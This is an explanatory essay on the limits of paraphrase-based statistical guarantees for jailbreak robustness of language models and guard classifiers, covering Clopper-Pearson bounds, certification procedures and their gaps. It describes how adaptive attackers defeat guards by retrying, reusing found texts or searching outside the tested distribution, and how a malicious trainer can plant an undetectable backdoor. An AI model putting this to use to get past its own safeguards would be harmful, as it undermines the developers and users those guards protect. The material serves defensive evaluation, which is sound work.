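# Limits of paraphrase-based robustness guarantees for language models

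## What a paraphrase-based guarantee states

A paraphrase-based robustness guarantee is a statistical upper bound on how often a language model, or a filter around one, fails when a program rewords its prompts. A tester takes a prompt, has a second language model reword it many times at random, feeds the rewordings to the system and counts the failures. The tester then uses standard statistics to calculate the bound from that count. The mathematics is sound and needs few assumptions, but whether the bound is relevant to a person trying to break the system depends on details that a headline such as "99% robust to paraphrase" leaves out.

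### Jailbreaks and guards

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that obtains the harmful answer anyway. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes jailbreaking as a user's attempt to design prompts that elicit objectionable content. A user who designs prompts can read the model's response and try again. An attacker who chooses prompts based on the defence or its earlier responses is called an adaptive attacker.

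Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. This requires judging whether each attempt succeeded. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, used the safety model Llama Guard 3 with a written rubric to label the attempts, and three people independently checked a subset of the labels.

Many companies also use a guard classifier, a model that labels the main model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe so that the system can block the unsafe ones. Some guards are small models trained for this task. Others are general-purpose models given a written policy and an instruction to answer BLOCK or ALLOW, as *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes. A guard can err by blocking a harmless request or by letting an attack through. The missed-attack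 rate is the share of malicious inputs that the guard lets through.

The failure set F contains the texts to which a bare model gives a harmful answer or, for a guard, the attacks it misses. Nobody can list F; testers can only submit texts and see whether each one is in it.

### What people do with a paraphrase engine

A paraphrase engine randomly rewords a text using a fixed model, instructions and sampling settings. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Given the input x, the engine produces some rewordings often, others rarely and most conceivable ones almost never. K(·|x) denotes this probability distribution over texts.

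Researchers most often use paraphrases to test models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five alternative phrasings of each question in a set of standard benchmarks, to see whether models' scores depended on the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between protecting one thing and another, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite each of its 285 prompts once, at temperature 0.4. On the 262 prompts that remained after screening, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in behaviour. The paper adds that this "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect", a caveat that safety papers could include more often.

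A paraphrasing engine can also rewrite prompts before they reach the model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this against an automated attack that appends a 20-token string, mostly gibberish, to a harmful request. They hoped the paraphraser would keep the request and garble the string. ChatGPT did the rewriting, with a one-line instruction and a temperature of 0.7. On Vicuna-7B the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without the string. On Guanaco-7B it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% without the string. On Alpaca-7B it fell from 96% to 88%, because that model already complied with 95% of the requests without the string. The rewriting also lowered quality on ordinary instructions, by about 10% overall and 15% for Guanaco.

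Those success rates are for attack strings designed without regard to the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues then used a different model as the paraphraser and attacked it directly, with full access to its parameters. They found an input that made it return a ten-token attack string unchanged. They expected this to be harder without access to the paraphraser's parameters or instructions. Later defences run the model on many altered copies of a prompt and take a vote over the results, which supports a different kind of guarantee.

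Paraphrase engines also supply training data. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) starts from the premise that a guard should give the same verdict on an answer and a faithful rewording of it. A language model rewords each answer in several ways, and the researchers use these rewordings to measure how much the guard's safety score changes, then to train the guard to score more consistently.

Only testing directly produces the guarantee discussed here. Rewriting changes the system and training changes the model, so a new test is needed after either one.

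### The guarantee in full

Let Z be one random rewording of the prompt x, and let p(x) be the chance that Z causes a failure:

p(x) = Pr[Z ∈ F], where Z ~ K(·|x).

The guarantee is that p(x) ≤ ε with confidence 1−δ. This means that a rewording generated by this engine from this prompt is in the failure set with probability at most ε, and that the procedure used to compute ε gives a wrong bound in at most a fraction δ of its uses. This is a distributional guarantee, which bounds how often a system fails on texts drawn from a specified distribution.

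Each symbol leaves implicit something that the tester held fixed. K covers the engine, its instructions, its sampling settings and any filter on its output. If the tester discards rewordings that have changed the meaning, the samples come only from those that remain. Refusals also act as a filter. GPT-4o mini declined to paraphrase 31 of the 53,966 benchmark questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered its safety mechanisms, and ChatGPT sometimes declined to reword the harmful prompts used by Jain and colleagues. Losing 31 ordinary exam questions matters little, but a test made up of harmful requests would probably have more gaps, and they would be among the requests the tester wants to examine.

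The bound depends a good deal on the source prompt x. *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, computed separate bounds for ten prompts, with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the probability of a safe answer was at least 0.79 for several prompts and at most 0.21 for three others, so an average over all ten would describe hardly any of them accurately.

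F depends on the target model, its sampling settings and the judge of harm. If the developer updates the model, F changes and the old bound applies only to the previous version. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to a single fixed prompt and saw no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0. When the same text can produce both harmful and harmless answers, it is not simply inside or outside F, so each trial has to combine one random rewording with one random answer, and the bound covers the two together. Jawad and colleagues avoid this by running their guard at temperature zero, which they treat as deterministic.

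Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators, and their mathematics works for any of them. But if the judge fails to detect a certain kind of harm, F excludes that harm, and drawing more samples does not correct the omission.

### From a count to a bound

The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934 for estimating a probability from a count of successes and failures. Suppose n independent rewordings produce k failures. The upper bound is the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures would be just barely believable, meaning that they would occur with probability δ:

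Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n rewordings fail. The method rules out any larger value of p because a larger p would make such a low failure count even less likely.

With no failures, the sum reduces to one term, (1−p)ⁿ = δ, and the upper bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For 300 independent rewordings with no failures, the bound at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%. As a check, if the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the probability of no failures in 300 rewordings would be 0.99³⁰⁰, just under 5%.

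A system that fails on 0.5% of rewordings would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time, and one that fails on 0.1% would pass them all about 74% of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 draws without a failure, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

This is a one-sided bound, so the whole 5% is the allowed chance of underestimating the failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which allots half of the 5% to a lower limit, and their formula gives about 1.2% for the same 300 clean draws. Both are correct, but a reader comparing two published figures needs to know which kind each one is.

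*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this type for a problem other than jailbreaks. The audit tests whether training small models to judge debates between other models has worsened their answers to related questions outside the training task. A failure is a rewording of such a question on which the judge has become worse by more than a set threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra first writes a deliberately varied batch of 100 rewordings, and the auditor checks them for failures. If there are none, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8 each supply up to 100 new, independently drawn rewordings for the statistical test.

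The separation is necessary because rewordings that a model writes to differ from one another are not independent draws, so the batch can expose a failure but cannot support a bound. In the test, if the first t rewordings from an engine all pass, the probability of passing is at least η^(1/t) with confidence 1−η. This is the zero-failure Clopper-Pearson bound with η in place of δ, stated for the pass rate instead of the failure rate. At 95% confidence, a full run of 100 draws without a failure gives a pass rate of at least 97%, and so a failure rate of at most about 3%. Wang and colleagues also prove that the confidence level still holds if the auditor watches the bound grow and stops at any point, though a single failure reduces the bound to zero.

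In one set of 222 questions, the search stage found failing rewordings for 90 questions when a 20-billion-parameter judge was trained on honest debates, and for 103 when it was trained on manipulated ones. The judge trained on manipulated debates still had higher ordinary accuracy on those questions, which is a fair argument for testing rewordings as well.

### Which randomness the 95% refers to

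The 95% refers to the chance involved in drawing the 300 rewordings. If the tester repeated the test many times with the same engine, prompt, model and judge, but drew 300 new rewordings and computed a new bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure rate. The rest would be too low because their samples happened to contain unusually few failures. Jawad and colleagues likewise state that the probability in their certificates is over the calibration data, the examples from which the bound is computed.

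ε, not the 95%, bounds the share of rewordings that are safe. The 95% is also not the chance that the next attacker fails, because the calculation doesn't include an attacker.

Independence is also lost if a developer uses the failing rewordings to repair the system and then counts them again as evidence. Jawad and colleagues use separate data to improve a guard's instructions and to certify the guard. Their search uses the certification data only through a restricted procedure that accounts for the reuse.

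*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes 99% bounds for 50 harmful prompts and notes that the 99% confidence applies to each bound separately, not to all 50 jointly. For a joint confidence of 1 − δ, a tester can compute each bound with δ divided by the number of prompts. With 50 prompts, 300 clean draws for each and 95% joint confidence, this raises the bound for each prompt from 1% to about 2.3%.

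Pooling the prompts requires less testing but gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a tester picks one of 200 prompts at random before each rewording, and one prompt fails every time while the other 199 never fail. The pooled failure rate is 0.5%, below a 1% bound, but anyone who starts from the bad prompt gets a failure on the first try.

### Most texts and every text

The alternative to a distributional guarantee is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every text in a threat set, however the text was found. The threat set contains the texts that the attacker is assumed to be able to submit. A single failing text in this set refutes a worst-case guarantee, whereas a guarantee for most texts drawn from K allows failures as long as K rarely produces them.

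Probabilistic robustness lies between these positions. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) developed it for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while adversarial training minimises the error under the worst small alteration of each image. Probabilistic robustness requires the classifier to be right on at least a share 1−ρ of random alterations of a given image, where ρ is a small tolerance. A per-prompt paraphrase guarantee has the same form, with rewordings in place of altered pixels and ε in place of ρ.

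Robey and colleagues prefer probabilistic robustness to worst-case robustness partly because worst-case training lowers accuracy on unaltered images to cover a few rare alterations. They prove that in a simple problem with two classes of points in d dimensions, the accuracy lost to probabilistic robustness shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d as d grows, for any fixed ρ above zero. At ρ = 0 the loss does not vanish. Worst-case learning can also need far more training examples, and for some problems no finite number suffices. Finally, finding the worst alteration of an image is a hard optimisation problem, whereas drawing random ones is easy.

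Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, show the benefits and drawbacks of the preference. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Training method | Correct, unaltered | Correct on at least 99% of random alterations | Correct under searched alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
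| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The random and searched alterations come from the same set, in which each pixel value may change by at most 8 steps out of 255. The classifier that scores best against random alterations scores worst against searched ones. Robey and colleagues present this as a trade-off that the user can adjust through ρ, and a smaller ρ does improve the result against searched alterations. Their choice seems right for sensor noise in a camera, because the noise is not selected to cause errors. But their premise is that a few rare events cause most of the trouble in worst-case training, and an adaptive attacker searches for those events.

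## Why the bound fails for chosen or differently produced attacks

### Trying again

An attacker who faces a 1% failure rate can simply try again. If each rewording from the engine causes a failure with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. The last figure comes from the same calculation as the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, which puts p below about 1% with 95% confidence when 300 attempts all fail.

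The guarantee still limits an attacker who only reruns the paraphraser, though it weakens with each try. If each try makes the model fail with probability at most ε, then by the union bound, the probability of at least one failure in N tries is at most Nε. Under a 1% bound, ten tries therefore succeed at most 10% of the time. This holds even if the tries depend on one another, and the confidence level carries over unchanged. At 100 tries, Nε reaches 100% and the rule becomes useless, although if the tries were independent, the attacker would still succeed at most about 63% of the time. With a bound of one in a million, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries succeeds at most 0.1% of the time. A strict bound combined with a cap on attempts therefore gives a developer real protection against this kind of attacker.

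The same arithmetic applies to a model with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability pᵢ of producing some harmful behaviour, so the chance of at least one such output from n queries is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ). If each query has a one-in-a-million probability, a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output. To predict this risk from a small test, they measured pᵢ for 100 to 1,000 queries, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extended the line to sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts of the highest pᵢ in the larger set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The forecasts lack the confidence level of a bound and assume the larger set comes from the same distribution as the test. Jones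 and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to non-adaptive attackers and note that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model.

Failures can also cluster, in which case repeated tries succeed less often than the formula predicts. Jawad and colleagues certified one guard at a missed-attack limit of 10% on BIPIA, a dataset of malicious instructions placed inside documents that a model reads. The guard missed 2% of fresh attacks. If every query had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 87% of attacks would succeed within 100 queries. In a test that allowed up to 100 queries per attack, at most 7% did. Presumably the guard caught most attacks in every variant and missed a few attacks in many variants. Two guards whose instructions came from ordinary prompt optimisers, with no limit on missed attacks, did much worse, with one letting 80% of attacks through by the 40th query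 and the other by the 100th. The certified guard also blocked 42% of harmless inputs. Jawad and colleagues call the repeated-query test a diagnostic and do not include it in their certificate.

### Choosing the text

After a few hundred tries, an attacker has probably found a rewording that works, and can submit it again or post it for others. A reused rewording is not a random draw from K, so ε no longer limits its chance of success. If the system always treats the same text the same way, the rewording works every time.

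A small construction shows that the guarantee alone cannot limit such an attacker at all. Take any text s with K(s|x) ≤ ε, and build a system that refuses everything except s, to which it gives a harmful answer. The failure set F contains only s, so

p(x) = K(s|x) ≤ ε.

The system satisfies the guarantee p(x) ≤ ε, but an attacker who submits s always succeeds. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't imply that every attacker succeeds less than 100% of the time.

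Suitable texts are easy to find because a paraphrase engine gives almost no probability to any one long sentence. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the engine gives each token in a 20-token rewording a probability of 0.5, the whole rewording has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A tester who draws 300 rewordings has about a 0.03% chance of seeing that sentence, and would need about three million draws for a 95% chance. Short texts and low temperatures are exceptions. At 0.9 per token, the same 20 tokens have a probability of 12%, and an engine at temperature zero puts all its probability on one rewording, so the test covers only that text.

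The failure set can also be large. A system could fail on ten thousand sentences, each with a probability of one in a million, and still satisfy a 1% bound, because their probabilities add up to 1%. It could also fail on any number of texts that the engine never produces, since those add nothing to the sum.

Formal definitions of robustness distinguish these cases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines adversarial robustness as one minus the risk under the worst attack in a specified family, and distinguishes it from stability, which measures how little a model's outputs change when its input changes slightly. Robey and colleagues point out that even with a tolerance of zero, probabilistic robustness is weaker than the worst-case condition, because it ignores any set of alterations that has probability zero under the random distribution. For paraphrases,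 a perfect score therefore covers every text the engine can produce but no others.

A dishonest supplier might deliberately build a system that fails on one secret sentence, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that testing would not reveal it. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a hidden check based on a digital signature, a cryptographic code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier reads part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the normal decision. The company can then sell applicants slightly altered versions of their applications that the classifier always approves.

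Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original is computationally infeasible, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. If a practical paraphrase engine produced such inputs at a noticeable rate, running it would be a feasible way to find one. So every practical engine must give essentially the same bound for both classifiers. The theorem covers classifiers with enough room in the input for a signature and assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not predict what ordinary models do.

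*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports results for an honestly trained filter. Redwood Research trained a classifier to reject the next sentence of a story if a character gets hurt in it. On randomly sampled continuations, the first version missed 2 of 2,447 injurious ones, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate. At the measured rate, someone who submitted random injurious continuations would need about 1,200 of them for each miss. Contractors who could type freely and watch the classifier's score took 20 minutes on average to find an injurious text that passed, or 13 minutes with a tool that suggested word replacements.

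The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the two tests used different cut-offs. The filter in the random test rejected any text scoring above roughly 0.002, whereas contractors could submit a text once it scored below 0.05, so some of the texts they found would have failed the stricter filter. Even so, contractors needed only minutes to find a text they could submit, and the random test gave no estimate of how long that would take.

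### Attacks from another distribution

Many attackers don't rerun the tester's engine or know any failing text in advance. They write prompts by hand, use another model or run a program that searches for attacks. Let Q be the distribution of the texts they submit, and let Q(F) and K(F) be the probabilities that a text drawn from Q or from K is in the failure set F. For a fixed source prompt x, K(F) is the probability p(x) that the tester bounded.

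The first way to carry the bound over uses the total variation distance TV(Q,K), the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and K give to the same event. Landing in F is one such event, so Q(F) − K(F) can't exceed that largest difference, and therefore

Q(F) ≤ K(F) + TV(Q,K).

With K(F) = 1% and TV = 0.3, at most 31% of attacks succeed. Such a distance could arise if 70% of attackers use the tester's engine and the other 30% write texts that the engine never produces. If all the texts from the second group succeed, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7%, just below the 31% bound.

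The second way compares the two distributions text by text. Suppose Q gives no text more than ρ times its probability under K. (This ρ is a ratio, unrelated to the tolerance of Robey and colleagues.) Adding up over the texts in F gives

Q(F) = Σ Q(s) ≤ ρ Σ K(s) = ρK(F).

With K(F) = 1% and ρ = 50, at most 50% of attacks succeed. A ρ of 50 would fit attackers who always write in a style that makes up 2% of the engine's output, and who otherwise choose their wording as the engine does. If all the engine's failures are in that style, half the texts in that style are failures, and these attackers reach the 50% limit. At ρ = 100 the limit is 100%, so the bound gives no information. If Q includes even one text that the engine never produces, no finite ρ exists.

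The same inequality covers retrying. Suppose an attacker draws N rewordings from the engine and submits the most promising one. The attacker can submit s only if it appears among the N draws, which has probability at most N·K(s|x). So ρ is at most N, and the limit is again Nε, however cleverly the attacker chooses. By contrast, an attacker who always submits the same 20-token sentence has a ρ of about a million and a TV of almost 1. Searching outside the engine's output therefore matters much more than choosing well within it.

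An attacker can use the tester's own engine to produce texts that the guarantee doesn't cover. If the attacker has the engine reword one of its own outputs, x′, the next text comes from K(·|x′), whereas the tester measured K(·|x). After a few rounds, the attacker can reach texts that the engine would almost never have produced from the original prompt, and the tester would need a new bound for every intermediate prompt.

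To apply either inequality, a tester needs a value for TV or ρ, and for human attackers neither is usually available. Calculating ρ requires the probability of each attack text under both K and Q. A tester can in principle calculate the probability under K by multiplying the engine's token probabilities, but many commercial models do not reveal them. Jawad and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude API has no setting for returning token probabilities and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. Nobody can calculate the probability under Q, which is the probability that the next attacker will type a particular sentence. Because ρ is a maximum over all texts, a single overlooked sentence can make it arbitrarily large.

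Collecting samples doesn't solve the problem for TV either. Suppose rewordings have 40 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, which gives each text a probability of about one in a trillion. Two sets of 10,000 rewordings from the same engine would then almost certainly share no text, just like two sets from engines whose outputs never overlap. A tester could train a classifier to distinguish human attacks from engine rewordings, but its success rate would give a lower limit on TV, and the inequality needs an upper limit. If the classifier fails, the two distributions may be close or the classifier may be poor.

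Many attack programs choose texts according to how the target responds. When the developer changes the guard, these programs find different texts, so Q changes and earlier estimates no longer apply. Some programs also return near-gibberish, such as the 20-token strings in the tests by Jain and colleagues. An engine instructed to write fluent rewordings would almost never produce such strings.

A tester who can draw enough independent samples from Q does not need K, because counting failures in those samples bounds Q(F) directly. Jawad and colleagues compute their certificates this way, using labelled attacks instead of rewordings. These guarantees are still distributional. Jawad and colleagues note that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate a certificate, and that the bound does not cover adaptive attackers.

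### More draws and more varied engines

The easiest improvement is to draw more rewordings, which helps against an attacker who reruns the engine. But even under a bound of one in a million, the system could fail on a 30-token rewording in which each token has probability 0.5, because that rewording has a probability of only about one in a billion.

A more varied engine helps in a different way, because it can lower ρ. If attackers favour a style that the old engine used 2% of the time and the new one uses 20% of the time, ρ falls from 50 to 5, other things being equal, and the same 1% bound now limits those attackers to 5%. Variety may also help testers find the worst rewordings. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found that these tended to be relatively distant from the original in the model's internal representation, so a tester who uses only mild rewordings may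 miss them.

An engine that covers more texts gives each one less probability on average, because the probabilities add up to one. If an engine picks uniformly from 1,000 rewordings, a 1% bound allows up to 10 of them to fail. If it picks uniformly from a million, the same bound allows up to 10,000 failures. The wider test covers more kinds of attack, but it also allows a thousand times as many failing texts for someone to find.

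Sampling can rule out every failure in a threat set in one case, when each text in the set has probability at least κ under the engine and the tester shows that K(F) is below κ. If the set has M texts, κ is at most 1/M, and reaching a bound that low at 95% confidence takes about 3M draws without a failure. For example, a prompt with ten words and three acceptable choices for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions. Sampling would need about 177,000 draws, whereas testing each version once takes 59,049 trials and, for a deterministic system, leaves no statistical uncertainty. With 20 words and five choices each, there are about 95 trillion versions, too many for either method. Worst-case certificates avoid this problem by covering many texts in a single analysis.

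A tester can also combine several paraphrasing engines so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) used only Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce five variants of each of 17 attack probes, with one request per probe, a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed random seed, and it lists its dependence on that model as a threat to validity. If five engines each supply a fifth of the sample, a combined failure rate of at most 1% still allows one engine to fail 5% of the time. Testing each engine separately avoids this problem, because if every engine fails at most 1% of the time, so does any mixture of them. For 95% confidence in all five bounds together, each engine needs 459 draws without a failure, or 2,295 in total, compared with about 300 when testing only one engine.

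Using five paraphrase engines is probably the most useful of the improvements that rely only on engines, but the bound still covers only mixtures of those five. The construction with one failing text, s, still works if each engine produces s with a probability of at most 1%, which is true of almost any long sentence. Adding engines does not help against the signature check described by Goldwasser and colleagues, because the cryptographic argument covers every practical engine and combination of engines.

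### Adding known attacks to the test

Testers can also include known attacks. For a deterministic system, each such test gives a definite result for that exact text, and a developer should want to know whether a published jailbreak still works. But it is a mistake to count these texts as random draws. Suppose a tester combines 300 random rewordings from K with 200 known attacks, the system blocks all 500, and the tester calculates a bound for 500 draws. The bound appears to fall from 1% to 0.6%, but the known attacks were not drawn from K, so the valid bound for K is still 1%.

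Known attacks are usually not a random sample of future ones. They are the attacks someone chose to publish or report, often ones developed against older systems, and attackers can see which ones the developer has blocked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that fixed test sets overstate robustness. Adaptive attackers bypassed 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

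Found attacks are more useful as new starting points. A tester can treat each one as a source prompt, have the engine reword it and compute a separate bound, which extends testing to rewordings of texts known to be dangerous. A developer can also train on the rewordings, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They collected 1,492 training examples from contractors' attacks, then added 12,514 machine paraphrases of successful attacks and, later, 4,904 attacks that contractors had written with the word-replacement tool. The training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

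The training made the classifier harder to beat but did not eliminate its failures. The final classifier caught more of the attacks that contractors had written against its predecessors. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining failures had probably been there from the start. On random story continuations, each of the four successive classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones. Testing on random samples therefore could not detect an improvement that doubled the attackers' work. This is a good reason to measure the effort needed to find an attack separately from the failure rate on random texts.

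Those times also depend on who was searching. Researchers on the team used the same tool and found clearer examples of injury than the contractors usually did, partly because they searched in different ways. The 26-minute average applies to one group of people using one tool, and a more skilled attacker could be much faster.

However, most people who use a model are not attacking it. Jones and colleagues observe that a deliberate search can find behaviour too rare to arise in practice, and can also miss behaviour if it is directed at the wrong places. Sampling from realistic prompts is better for predicting accidental failures among ordinary users, and a more varied engine may well be worth the extra effort for that purpose.

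### Defences that work without the guarantee

A defence may still stop attackers whom its guarantee does not cover. The guarantee can hold even if the defence is useless against them, as the construction with one failing text shows, but it can also hold if the defence stops them all. Someone has to attack the actual system to find out how well it resists them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against an automated attacker that wrote fluent prompts and searched further against each defence. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in 74% of 300 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter guard model reduced this to 3%. With five of the other six safeguards, the success rate stayed within the undefended model's uncertainty range of 69% to 79%. The comparison is very useful for a developer choosing between these defences, but a different attacker might do better against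 the guard.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a related defence, using a Gemma 4 model as the attacker and a different model as the target. The defence withstood 94% of a fixed set of attacks and did only modestly worse against the adaptive attacker. The paper still states that developers can measure and reduce the failures of defences inside the model's own text processing, but can never guarantee that none remain. It uses the word "guarantee" only for a control outside the model that blocks unauthorised actions whatever text the model produces.

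Rewording can even make attacks less effective. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a layered defence whose first check compares each prompt with a stored collection. GPT-4o mini repeatedly reworded 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at the model ChatGLM3-6B to get them past this check. Of these, 232 passed the first check, 48 also passed the second, and 20 (1.4%) obtained a harmful answer. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so the changes that hid the attacks from the first check seem to have weakened many of them. However, the rewording program adapted only to the first check and stopped as soon as a prompt passed it, so an attacker who kept adjusting the prompts in response to the final answers would be a harder test.

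## Certificates estimated from sampled prompts

Jawad and colleagues certify guards from labelled attacks, without a paraphrase engine. Their guards are general-purpose language models, and the developer can change only the system prompt, which describes what to block. The goal is a system prompt that lets through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a chosen limit, α. Their two search procedures, CPS and CRISP, both certify the result but differ in how much the search may use the data behind the certificate.

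### CPS: write the candidates, then test them

CPS randomly splits a set of labelled attacks and harmless inputs into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. BIPIA, the dataset of malicious instructions hidden in documents, supplies 301 attacks for training, 903 for certification and 294 for the test.

CPS then draws 20 random samples from the training part and runs an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, on each. This produces 20 candidate system prompts before the procedure uses any certification data.

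Next, the guard judges all 903 certification attacks with each candidate. CPS counts each candidate's misses and converts the count into a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the missed-attack rate. It discards every candidate whose bound is above α and picks the remaining one that lets through the largest share of the harmless certification inputs. If no candidate remains, CPS returns nothing.

Jawad and colleagues allow a 10% chance of a wrong certificate. If each of the 20 bounds had a 10% chance of being too low, and the errors were independent, at least one would be too low 88% of the time, and CPS might pick the candidate with that bound. CPS therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% by the number of candidates, so each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low.

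The paper gives the number of certification attacks but not how many each candidate missed. That is enough to recompute the pass mark, which is the largest number of misses k for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(903, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9⁹⁰³⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.005.

For α = 10%, a candidate gets a certificate if it misses at most 67 of the 903 attacks (7.4%). If the developer had tested only one candidate, with the whole 10% allowance, the limit would have been 78 misses. Trying 20 candidates therefore lowers the limit by 11, which seems a small drawback given the wider choice.

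With a smaller dataset, the observed missed-attack rate must be much further below the limit. Deepset, a collection of direct attacks, leaves only 149 attacks for certification, and a candidate can miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) to pass at the same limit. No CPS candidate did. On BIPIA, even a guard that caught all 903 attacks would have a bound of 0.6%. Certifying a missed-attack rate of 0.1% with 20 candidates would take about 5,300 attacks without a miss.

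The guarantee for the choice among certified candidates is looser. With 897 harmless certification inputs and a further 10% chance of error, the selected prompt's true pass rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified candidate's. The two chances of error add up to 20%, so the safety and usefulness claims both hold with 80% confidence.

### CRISP: let the search see some of the results

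CPS cannot recover if GEPA never writes a good enough prompt. CRISP continues the search for up to 20 rounds, with up to two new prompts in each. One is a rewrite of the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless training inputs, and is meant to let more of them through. The other is a rewrite of the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and is meant to catch the ones it misses. The language model that writes them receives a few examples of errors, all from the training data.

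CRISP guides this search by using the certification attacks to check which prompts pass. If the rewriter had access to every certification attack that a prompt missed, the certificate would be invalid, because the rewriter could add a line to the prompt for each one. The final guard would then block all 903 certification attacks while missing as many new attacks as before.

CRISP therefore uses the certification data only through Guess-and-Check, a procedure for reusing test data that Jawad and colleagues adapt to their bounds. The procedure first computes an upper bound, the guess, from the training attacks. If the guess is above α, the prompt fails and the certification data are not used. Otherwise, the procedure computes the bound from the certification attacks. If the guess is higher than this bound, the check succeeds and the guess becomes the certificate. A successful check gives the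 search no information about the certification attacks except that their bound was lower than the guess.

If the guess is not higher, the check fails. Guess-and-Check then rounds the certification miss rate down to a coarse grid and adds a margin large enough to keep the result above the true certification bound. The search receives this figure and continues. Every check makes later checks stricter, and failed checks tighten them much more than passed ones. The search stops when no valid rounding remains.

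The proof lists every prompt that CRISP might submit. With the training data and the rewriter's random choices held fixed, the next prompt depends only on the results of earlier checks, and each result is either "passed" or one of a limited number of rounded values. The possible prompts therefore form a tree that can be drawn before looking at any certification attacks, and the certification data only determine which branch the search follows.

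Each prompt in the tree gets a small allowance for error, and the allowances add up to at most 10%. So with 90% confidence every bound in the tree is valid, including those on the branch the search takes. Successful checks keep the tree narrow because they have only one possible result. If the search used exact miss counts, each check would have 904 possible results and the tree would grow enormously.

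The allowance for one check is

β = 0.10 · cᵢ · c_f / ν, where cⱼ = 6 / (π²(j+1)²).

Here i is the number of earlier checks, f is the number that failed, and ν is the number of ways those results could have come out. The weights cⱼ add up to one. If every check succeeds, ν is 1 and the allowance is 3.7% for the first check, 0.9% for the second, 0.4% for the third and about 0.009% for the twentieth. From the third check on, CRISP requires more evidence than CPS, which gives every candidate 0.5%.

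Another, less obvious source of strictness is that the guess must also fall below α, and on BIPIA it is based on only 301 training attacks. At α = 10%, a prompt can miss at most 20 of these at the first check. If every earlier check succeeds, that maximum falls to about 12, or 4%, by the twentieth. This probably explains why CRISP's guards missed far fewer attacks than the 10% limit allows. The table shows the share of BIPIA test attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless inputs let through.

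| Guard model and method | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, CPS | 6% / 84% | 12% / 86% | 25% / 88% |
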